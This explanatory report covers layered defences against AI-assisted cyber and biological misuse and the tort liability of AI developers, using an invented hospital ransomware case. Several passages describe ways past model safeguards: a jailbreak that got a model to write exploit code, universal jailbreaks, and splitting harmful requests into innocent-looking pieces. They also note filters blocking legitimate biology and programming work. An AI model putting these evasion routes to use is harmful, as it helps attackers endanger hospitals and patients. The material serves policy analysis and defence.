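| Target's own security | 80% | 10 | 9.8 | 4 |
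| Detection and response | 50% | 5 | 4.9 | 2 |

The total number of successes rises only from 5 to 6.9, and a company that measured its safeguards over all 1,000 attempts would still find that they stopped about 88%. But skilled attackers probably do more damage. If a casual attacker's success does one unit of harm and a skilled attacker's does ten, the total harm is 24.9 units, and skilled attackers cause 20 of them.

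This changes which defence to improve next. The developer could raise its safeguards from 90% to 99%, or the targets could raise their security from 80% to 90%.

| Change | Successful attempts | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 24.9 |
| Safeguards raised to 99% | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Target's security raised to 90% | 3.5 | 12.5 |

Better safeguards prevent more attacks, but better security at the target prevents much more harm, because only that change affects skilled attackers. If all attackers faced the same odds and did the same damage, better safeguards would prevent much more harm. With these figures, better security at the target prevents more harm once a skilled attacker's success does about twice the damage of a casual attacker's. If all the attackers used an open-weight model with the refusals removed, the first two layers would stop nobody and 100 attempts would succeed.

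These numbers are not estimates, and Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as limited. But the example shows why a single success rate for a safeguard means little unless we know who was trying to get past it. Bunn criticises measures of guards' "effectiveness" on these grounds, because a force that can beat three attackers may be hopeless against ten. Nuclear regulators deal with this by specifying the attack a site must be able to defeat, which they call the design basis threat.

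### Layers that fail together

The skilled attackers in the example do so much damage because whatever gets them past the safeguards also gets them past the account checks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the risk can depend on whether defences fail together. Suppose ten safety measures each fail one time in ten, and a disaster happens only if they all fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If anything that defeats one measure defeats them all, the chance is one in ten, so nine of the measures add nothing.

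Real barriers usually fall in between. In the English and Welsh survey, window locks alone gave about 6.6 times the protection of no devices, and door locks alone gave 2.8 times. If the two worked independently, a house with both should have had about 18 times the protection, but the measured figure was 12.5. The comparison is rough, partly because the result for window locks alone was not statistically significant.

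Dung and Mai then checked seven techniques for making AI models behave safely against seven conditions in which the techniques might fail. The techniques that are easiest to add to current models train them on feedback from people or from other models, and these techniques shared almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it mainly concerns models that misbehave, not users who misuse them.

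Defences against misuse deserve the same check. Refusals and filters both depend largely on the text of a request, so a user who breaks a harmful task into innocent-looking parts may get past both. The same company often runs the refusals, filters and account checks, so one bad decision by its managers, a latent failure in Reason's terms, can weaken all three layers at once.

Using AI to build more of the layers could make the problem worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software that AI models write, protect and test, argues that models from the same source have the same blind spots, so one may write a flaw into a program and the others may miss it. Its evidence includes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had five coding agents write 48 versions of one program, using 23 models and three programming languages. Many versions still failed in the same ways.

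A criminal may fool a filter by disguising a request, but the disguise doesn't affect backups that the hospital keeps off its network. For this reason, Dung and Mai think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different ways from the others over one that fails less often but at the same time as them. The hospital's managers could use the same principle to choose their next security measure.

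### When each party counts on the others

Adding layers can also change how people behave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes Sagan's three mechanisms. In common-mode error, a single fault, such as a guard who secretly works for the terrorists, undermines the whole force. In social shirking, each guard does less because the others are there. In overcompensation, people take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simple security system supported two of the three.

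Shirking is the main worry in the hospital case. The hospital may put off an update because AI companies have filters. The deployer may skip account checks because the developer trained the model to refuse, and the developer may spend less on safeguards because hospitals ought to look after their own networks. Vollaard and van Ours mention that better police protection may similarly make householders less careful, and a promise of full compensation could have the same effect.

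In the invented example, a small drop in the targets' own security can outweigh the benefit of better safeguards. Suppose the developer raises its safeguards to 99%, and the targets respond by letting their security slip from 80% to 70%. Total harm rises from 24.9 units to 30.7. The benefit disappears once the targets' security falls below about 76%.

How much people relax is uncertain. In one of Sagan's calculations, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn replied that there were no public data on how strong the effect was. If each newcomer instead cut the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force would do far better and never collapse. He added that extra guards could also make each other more effective, because guards who expect to lose may run, and they are more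 likely to stand and fight if they have enough colleagues to win.

Some layers give people little chance to become careless. The Dutch locks came with the house, whereas earlier research cited by Vollaard and van Ours found that advice, publicity and subsidies had done little or nothing to make householders protect their homes better. A hospital's nearest equivalent is software that installs its own security fixes. Where a layer does depend on daily care, managers can test whether people are still careful. American nuclear sites must undergo mock attacks, and a hospital can hire penetration testers for the same purpose.

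## Which defensive layers exist for cyber and biological misuse, and how well do they work?

To carry out an attack with an AI model's help, a criminal has to get access to a capable model, get useful answers past its filters, obtain whatever else the attack needs, find a vulnerable target and finish before anyone stops them. Different people run the defences at each of these steps.

| Layer | Who runs it | Who pays for it |
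|---|---|---|
| Staged release and trusted access | The developer, sometimes under government orders | The developer, in lost sales and free credits, and users who go through the checks |
| Request filters and account monitoring | The developer and the deployer | The same companies, and honest users whose requests the filters block |
| Controls on inputs | Companies that sell made-to-order DNA, and researchers who keep unfixed flaws secret | Mostly the sellers and their customers |
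| Hardening of targets | Software makers, volunteer programmers and organisations such as hospitals | The same people, with some help from AI companies |
| Detection and recovery | Security staff, police and public health agencies | The targets, their insurers and taxpayers |

### Staged release and trusted access

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group and widens access later. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its strongest model for security work. Users had to verify their identity before doing high-risk security work, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still prohibited verified users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission. It also set aside $10 million in credits for defenders.

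The checks have since become stricter. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI added further tiers for people willing to prove more about their work. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members must show a government identity document and, from 1 September 2026, log in with a key stored on a physical device. The key helps stop criminals who steal a verified researcher's password, which an identity check cannot do.

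On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that maintain important software access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. The founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and there were about 50 partners by May. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's cyber filters, to Glasswing partners. When those filters detect a request about cybersecurity, an older model answers instead.

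In August, Anthropic added an option between the two. Under the plan in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't give the model their own instructions. Anthropic argues that a user who receives only a fix can do less damage than one who can steer the model. That seems right for fixes, but a list of flaws is also useful to attackers, so this arrangement depends on checking that the customer owns the code.

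OpenAI combined several of these methods when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

It is hard to measure how many criminals such checks keep out, because those who never apply leave no record. The checks probably deter people with no plausible professional identity but do less against organised groups. The programmes also let a few companies decide who counts as a defender. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic would not release details of its results and expected outsiders to trust it. Outsiders have little choice but to do so unless a statute requires an outside audit.

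Governments can use the same power. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that older and weaker models could do the same. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the episode, but it names the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned at first only to some American organisations, so foreign defenders in Glasswing had to wait longer.

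### The defenders' head start

The best argument for staged release is that it gives defenders the strongest models first, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have tools of the same quality. This head start ends when an open-weight model matches the restricted ones.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated this head start. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, while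 DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI concluded that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Other measurements roughly agree. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap for the later GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's range. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at developing exploits (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

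The gap between restricted and open models can look smaller in practice. The testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated corporate networks, according to *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian Mediafax article relaying a WIRED report. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the goals and an open DeepSeek model 73%. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network to another's, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model 21.

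AISI warned that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the big jump in ability that Mythos Preview and another closed model made in April 2026. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November. The benefit of Glasswing would then depend on how much defenders repaired in about seven months, because afterwards anyone could run a comparable model without filters.

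### Request filters and account monitoring

A criminal who uses a hosted model must next get past its filters. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers. But AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the filter would block new techniques.

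Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that its staff can notice an attempt before anyone uses the jailbreak at scale. This makes monitoring as important as blocking, but monitoring reduces customers' privacy. For models as capable as Mythos, Anthropic now keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. It promises not to train models on these records, to log every time a person views them, and to delete them after the 30 days in almost all cases. Customers who handle confidential medical or legal information have to decide whether those promises are enough.

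Filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin unusually wide for Fable 5, and the new filter blocks even more legitimate requests during routine programming. According to Anthropic's early figures in June, the filters interfered with fewer than 5% of sessions, but the effect varies widely by profession. A biologist could run into the filters all day, because Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, while a marketing copywriter may never notice them.

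### Does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

The case for blocking so much biology depends on how much a model adds to what people can already find online. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants attempted practical tasks that together represented part of the work of producing a virus.

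In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, the main measure, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. This difference, about four people against five, was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible values ranged from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

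The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished that only a very large effect would have shown up on the main measure. It also does not show how much AI helps trained biologists, who start from a much higher level.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In June 2026, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They outperformed specialised biology models, although nobody had trained them for the task. Anthropic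 pointed out that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

This evidence shows that a model can answer a difficult question on a computer, whereas the trial by Hong and colleagues measured what people managed to do at a laboratory bench. A trial with newer models and more experienced participants would help to connect the two kinds of evidence. Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology filters, at first only by selection.

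### Controls on inputs

Someone who has instructions for making a virus still needs materials. Laboratories often order custom DNA from companies that make it, so these suppliers can act as a checkpoint. A supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real organisation with a legitimate reason to buy.

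Many large suppliers have screened voluntarily for years at their own expense. But screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can be cheaper and faster. People with bad intentions will look for such a supplier, so voluntary screening is weakest against the people it is meant to stop.

In 2024, the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which still needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. At the end of 2025, neither the US, the UK nor the EU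 required every supplier to screen.

There is better evidence on how well nucleic acid screening software works than on its effect on criminals, because nobody can easily count the attackers it has discouraged from ordering. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found gaps in screening programs that suppliers use. They told the suppliers before publishing, and updates closed much of the gap. This suggests that screening, like an AI company's filters, needs regular updating.

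Cyberattacks require little more than a computer, so they have no equivalent of made-to-order DNA that can be controlled. The closest thing is knowledge of an unfixed software flaw. By convention, researchers keep such a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix appears if that comes sooner. This protection is temporary because attackers learn where to look once the flaw is published. Attempts to exploit the Java flaw of November 2026 began within days of the public warning.

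### Hardening of targets

Glasswing was designed to strengthen one defensive layer, the fixing of software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software, but did not give the total repaired. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

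Fuller figures exist for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic scans these projects itself and reports the flaws it finds to their maintainers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November, covering flaws of every severity found by any of its Claude models.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
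| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of all the flaws the models had found. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of those are probably false alarms. Even so, models now find flaws much faster than maintainers fix them.

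Open-source flaws are slow to be fixed partly because many projects depend on volunteers. In *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, Higgins quotes a security executive who says that having a single maintainer is quite common, because many projects begin with one person solving their own problem. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies fix their own code much faster. Customers of one Anthropic security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

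VulnCheck, a company that sells information about security flaws, disputes how much Glasswing has achieved. Its article *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public list of individual findings marked only 217 as fixed, about a third of the number on Anthropic's dashboard. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%.

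These are good reasons to distrust the headline totals. VulnCheck's other main finding is harder to interpret: attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. That could mean that most of the flaws were unimportant, but it could also mean that defenders used their head start to fix the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

More money is now going into repairs. In August, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source projects. The credits pay for the use of its models, but the scarce resource is the time of people who understand the code. IBM and Red Hat have put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers into a programme called Lightwell, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. It has repaired more than 400 previously unknown flaws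 in Java software. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that customers receive fixes adapted to the old versions they still run, while everyone else has to wait for a public release. The early adopters are mostly large banks, and a small hospital may well run the same software without belonging to the programme.

Even well-protected targets may not hold out for long. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security settings and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

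The network was easier to attack than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the reasons, including a misconfigured router that gave the models a better starting position, an important Windows protection that was switched off, and missing updates from September onwards. The network was also small and had no real users. The test therefore does not prove that these models can break into any well-run organisation, but it suggests that careful configuration is not enough by itself.

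### Detection and recovery

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to an alarm. A 15-hour run would give such staff time to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines. The test did not show whether a model could evade a capable security team, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that it could.

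The hospital attacks of autumn 2026 suggest how much a hospital's response can matter. The University of New Mexico's hospitals, which shut their computers down quickly, recovered within a day, while the small New Hampshire hospital still lacked some services weeks later. Two cases are too few to show whether speed, money or the type of attack made the difference. But a hospital's response works the same way whether the attacker used a restricted model, an open-weight model or none.

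AI can help with this layer too. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account. This is a single example from the company that sells the model, so it shows that such help is possible but not how often it works.

In biology, doctors and public health agencies detect outbreaks, mostly with public money. Recovery depends on treatments, vaccines and measures that slow the spread of disease, which take far longer than restoring files after a cyberattack. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines eleven months later, which was exceptionally fast. An outbreak can spread a long way in that time, so a barrier that stops a biological attack early, such as DNA screening, matters more than its counterpart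 in cybersecurity.

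## When is a developer legally responsible for what a user does?

Suppose every layer fails in the hospital case, and the patient who suffered lasting harm sues the developer of the model. In the United States she would normally sue under state tort law. Each state has its own, which judges have made mostly by deciding cases. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

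To win, the patient has to prove five things: that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach was a factual cause of her injury, that it was also a "proximate" cause (one close enough for the law to count), and that she suffered a kind of damage the law compensates. She has to prove the same things if she sues the deployer that sold the coding assistant.

### Duty

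A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm normally owes this duty to the people at risk, even without a contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) applies this to AI developers, who would owe the duty to everyone their activities foreseeably endanger, including a patient in an ambulance.

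But judges make exceptions, and these matter because a judge usually decides whether a duty exists before trial. A developer that wins on that question never faces a jury, which would decide whether it was careful enough. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), for example, California's highest court held that employers have no duty to stop workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families. The court accepted that such infections were foreseeable but thought that liability would burden the community too heavily.

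Judges often consider such an exception in cases of misuse by customers. Courts look for guidance to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 19, people can be negligent if their conduct foreseeably makes it possible for somebody else to do wrong. Comment h to that section, which Ramakrishnan quotes, warns that such conduct is often ordinary. An eye-catching billboard will distract some drivers, some car buyers will drive recklessly, and some adults who buy guns will use them for crimes. The drafters thought it would be "troublesome" to let juries decide in every such case whether a shop should have screened its customers, so they wanted judges to consider the public consequences first. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether a customer has a driving licence.

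A judge could dismiss the patient's claim because selling a coding assistant to a stranger looks a lot like selling a car to one. The patient could answer that OpenAI and Anthropic already check customers before giving them the riskiest cyber abilities, so it is reasonable to expect screening. That answer is good for a model that writes working exploits but much weaker for one that explains how networks work.

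Ramakrishnan thinks developers should be responsible for some misuse of their models but not all of it. He rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the AI industry, that they should never be responsible. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and finds it implausible that the developer should be liable simply because it released the model. He leaves the exact limits open, and suggests that judges may often need to dismiss claims of this kind early.

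### Breach

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would have taken. Jurors would hear how the developer tested the model, which safeguards it installed and what its competitors did. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Following every regulation helps a defendant but usually doesn't rule out a finding of negligence.

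A successful jailbreak would not prove a breach, since no filter stops everything. The jury would want to know why this jailbreak got through. If the company's monitoring had flagged the criminal's repeated requests for an exploit and nobody had looked at them, the patient would have a strong case. If he had split the work into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts, she might have no case.

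A developer also can't defend itself simply by saying that no safeguard would have worked, because releasing the model may itself have been careless. Ramakrishnan relies here on *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use.

### Factual cause

The patient must next show that she would not have been injured but for the developer's carelessness. Showing that the criminal used the model isn't enough. If the developer's mistake was to skip a safety test, she has to show that the test would have led the developer to add a filter or withhold the model, and that this would have stopped the attack.

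This is difficult in the hospital case. The flaw was already known and a fix was available, so the criminal might have studied the fix and written the exploit himself. He might also have used another model. The gap of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured between closed and open-weight models therefore has some legal importance, because a developer whose model is well ahead of the open ones can't easily argue that the criminal had an equally good alternative.

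Courts sometimes relax the standard of proof when the defendant's negligence is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the federal judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In an older case that went further, a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The defendant had to pay full damages, although a search would quite possibly have failed. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be similarly lenient towards plaintiffs who have strong evidence of a developer's carelessness, but no court is obliged to be.

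### Foreseeability and the criminal's choice

The outcome of most claims of this kind depends on foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of harm. Foreseeability can determine whether the defendant owed a duty of care, and it is central to proximate cause.

The developer will argue that the criminal's decision to attack was an intervening act, a later choice by someone else that breaks the legal link between the developer's conduct and the injury. Hart and Honoré defended this view of causation. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that misuse by a third party breaks the link only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Section 449 of the earlier Restatement (Second) of Torts gives the reason: if the risk of a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, the crime can't excuse the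 defendant. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock on the front door of a block of flats cannot escape liability for an assault in the hallway because a criminal committed it.

The result then depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the harm. The patient's lawyer will say that someone used a model known for its hacking ability to attack an organisation that people depend on. The developer's lawyer will say that a man posing as a programmer got hold of an exploit, that one hospital was late with one update, and that an ambulance took a longer route that night. Courts generally require only that the type of harm be foreseeable, not every step that led to it. A company that rates its model as able to attack well-protected systems will also struggle to say that it never expected an attack, and hospitals have diverted ambulances after cyber incidents before.

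The hospital's late update is another intervening act, but it is less likely to defeat the patient's claim. Courts rarely let one party's carelessness excuse another's. In most states the jury would instead assign each party a share of the fault.

Foreseeability is a loose concept, and van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. States also consider it at different stages. In California, a judge considers it when deciding whether a duty exists. The highest courts of Arizona and Iowa have adopted the Restatement (Third)'s approach, which excludes foreseeability from the duty question and normally leaves it to the jury. A patient with a borderline case would therefore be more likely to reach a jury in Iowa than in California.

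States have differed widely on whether gun makers are liable for crimes committed with their guns. In 1985, Maryland's highest court held makers of cheap handguns strictly liable to the victims of crimes committed with them, but the state's legislature later reversed the rule. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. In 2003, Indiana's highest court let the city of Gary proceed with a suit against gun makers and dealers that it accused of supplying the illegal market. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to divide similarly over AI misuse.

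### Damage

The patient has a bodily injury, which negligence law protects against most fully. The hospital is in a weaker position, because much of its loss is lost income and the cost of repairing its systems. American courts generally refuse compensation for purely financial loss unless the parties had a contract or some other special relationship, so the hospital would have to argue that encrypting its files damaged its property. If the criminal had only looked around the network and the hospital had to pay for an investigation, Ramakrishnan thinks current tort law would give the hospital nothing.

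### The gun-seller statute

In 2005, after a wave of lawsuits by American cities, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. It bars most civil suits against licensed gun makers and dealers for harm caused by the criminal misuse of their products. The Act is the closest American law comes to a rule that only the person who misuses a product is liable for the harm.

The act still lets victims sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone the seller had reason to think would misuse it. They can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if that violation was a proximate cause of the harm. They can sue over a defective gun too, unless someone fired it in a deliberate criminal act. In that case the act treats the shooter's choice as the sole proximate cause, so a victim can't sue on the grounds that a better safety device would have prevented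 the shooting.

Courts have disagreed about how wide the second exception is. In 2019, Connecticut's highest court allowed families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School to sue over how Remington had advertised the rifle used in the attack, and in 2022 the families settled for $73 million. The US Supreme Court was stricter in 2025, when it unanimously ended Mexico's suit against American gun makers. Mexico had argued that the companies knew some dealers were supplying traffickers, but the court held that this did not amount to helping the traffickers commit their crimes.

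The act covers only guns and ammunition, so it doesn't protect AI developers. Under a similar rule for AI, the patient would lose against a developer whose filters were merely poor. She would have a chance only if the company had broken a specific law or ignored signs of what this particular customer was planning.

### A malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan wants to keep negligence as the basis of AI liability but sees two gaps in it. One is that a person injured by a model's outrageous behaviour may need experts to show what the developer did wrong, and many of the people with the necessary knowledge have worked for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access.

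Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. Judges already let juries infer negligence from some accidents that rarely happen when people are careful, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. He would let a jury draw the same inference when a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, without further proof of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. He suggests that a malfunction could be defined as behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, that violates clear expectations of safety, or that the developer specifically meant the model to avoid.

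How much this would help the hospital's patient depends on what the model did. If it wrote an exploit for a man who convincingly claimed to maintain the software, it did something that would not be a crime for a human programmer fooled in the same way. If it was told about the ransom and then moved through the hospital's network itself, its conduct is much closer to a human criminal's. The third definition would cover more cases, since developers usually don't want their models to help criminals, but it could also send almost every case involving a successful jailbreak to a jury.

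The other gap is in the duty of care. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts making clever remarks about the market. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader, and under existing doctrine a person defrauded by a carelessly designed AI sales agent might also have no claim against its developer. He therefore proposes a duty to take care not to release models that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. He justifies this partly on the grounds that developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour. He admits that this is not a standard argument, because the victim may never have heard of those promises.

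### A broader test of foreseeability

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) makes a related proposal about personal injuries caused by AI agents that work with little or no human supervision. In one example, an agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer may say that nobody could have predicted the error. Abungu replies that developers chose to build systems whose workings they don't fully understand, because such systems perform better, and it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

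He would leave the law unchanged in states where it already favours injured people. Elsewhere, judges would decide duty by broad category and accept, for example, that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction or misuse. Juries would still examine the facts of each case when deciding breach and proximate cause, which is meant to limit liability. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, had proposed a similarly broad view of foreseeability, but at the proximate cause stage.

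Abungu's argument applies better to the scheduling agent than to the criminal, because the unpredictable element in the hospital case is largely a person's choice rather than something the developer designed. His proposal still explicitly covers misuse. A broad category would protect the patient's claim from a judge who might otherwise dismiss it, but the category would not help her prove that the developer was careless.

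### A duty to protect or warn

Sometimes a company has reason to worry about a specific user, beyond knowing that its model could be misused. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia because of concerning behaviour. It considered telling the police but decided that the case did not meet its threshold, an immediate risk of severe physical harm. On 10 February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in which nine people died, including her.

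*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) draws on the Tarasoff case to compare AI companies to psychotherapists. Prosenjit Poddar told staff treating him at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They informed the campus police, who questioned him and let him go, and he killed her. In 1976, California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect reasonably identifiable people whom their patients seriously threaten. By Lior's count, 29 states now require therapists to protect or warn, 17 allow them to, and 4 have no rule.

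Lior proposes a narrow version for AI companies, which would apply when automated systems flag a conversation as dangerous. The company might then have to restrict the account or, in extreme cases, alert the authorities. She points out that therapists must break a promise of confidentiality to warn anyone, while AI companies have made weaker promises.

She also takes the objections seriously. Even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and AI companies have millions of users, many of whom say violent things without meaning them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 in every million users are planning serious violence, and that a filter catches all 10 but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,010 people per million users, about 1,000 of them harmless. Reporting them all to the police would do a good deal of harm.

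A duty based on knowledge may also tempt companies to stop looking for misuse. Lior thinks courts would not accept this wilful blindness as an excuse. That seems likely if a company switched off monitoring it already had, but less certain if it never built any.

The hospital case has no named target like Tarasoff, because the criminal asked about a program that many hospitals use. But the company would not need to predict which hospital he would attack. It could close his account and tell the program's maker that someone was trying to exploit a particular flaw, without naming him. Such a duty would intrude less on users' privacy than reports to the police would.

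### Product liability

If a court treats the model as a product, the patient can also argue that it was defective. She would probably allege a defective design or a missing warning, since a manufacturing defect, where one item leaves the factory different from the rest, is unlikely to matter.

Many states judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits and asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Here the alternative might be a better filter or a check on who was asking. The developer would reply that the same change would have blocked honest programmers, so the argument would be very similar to the one about negligence. Other states ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, which is an awkward test when the victim never used it. A warning would not have helped much, because the criminal already knew that hacking hospitals endangers people.

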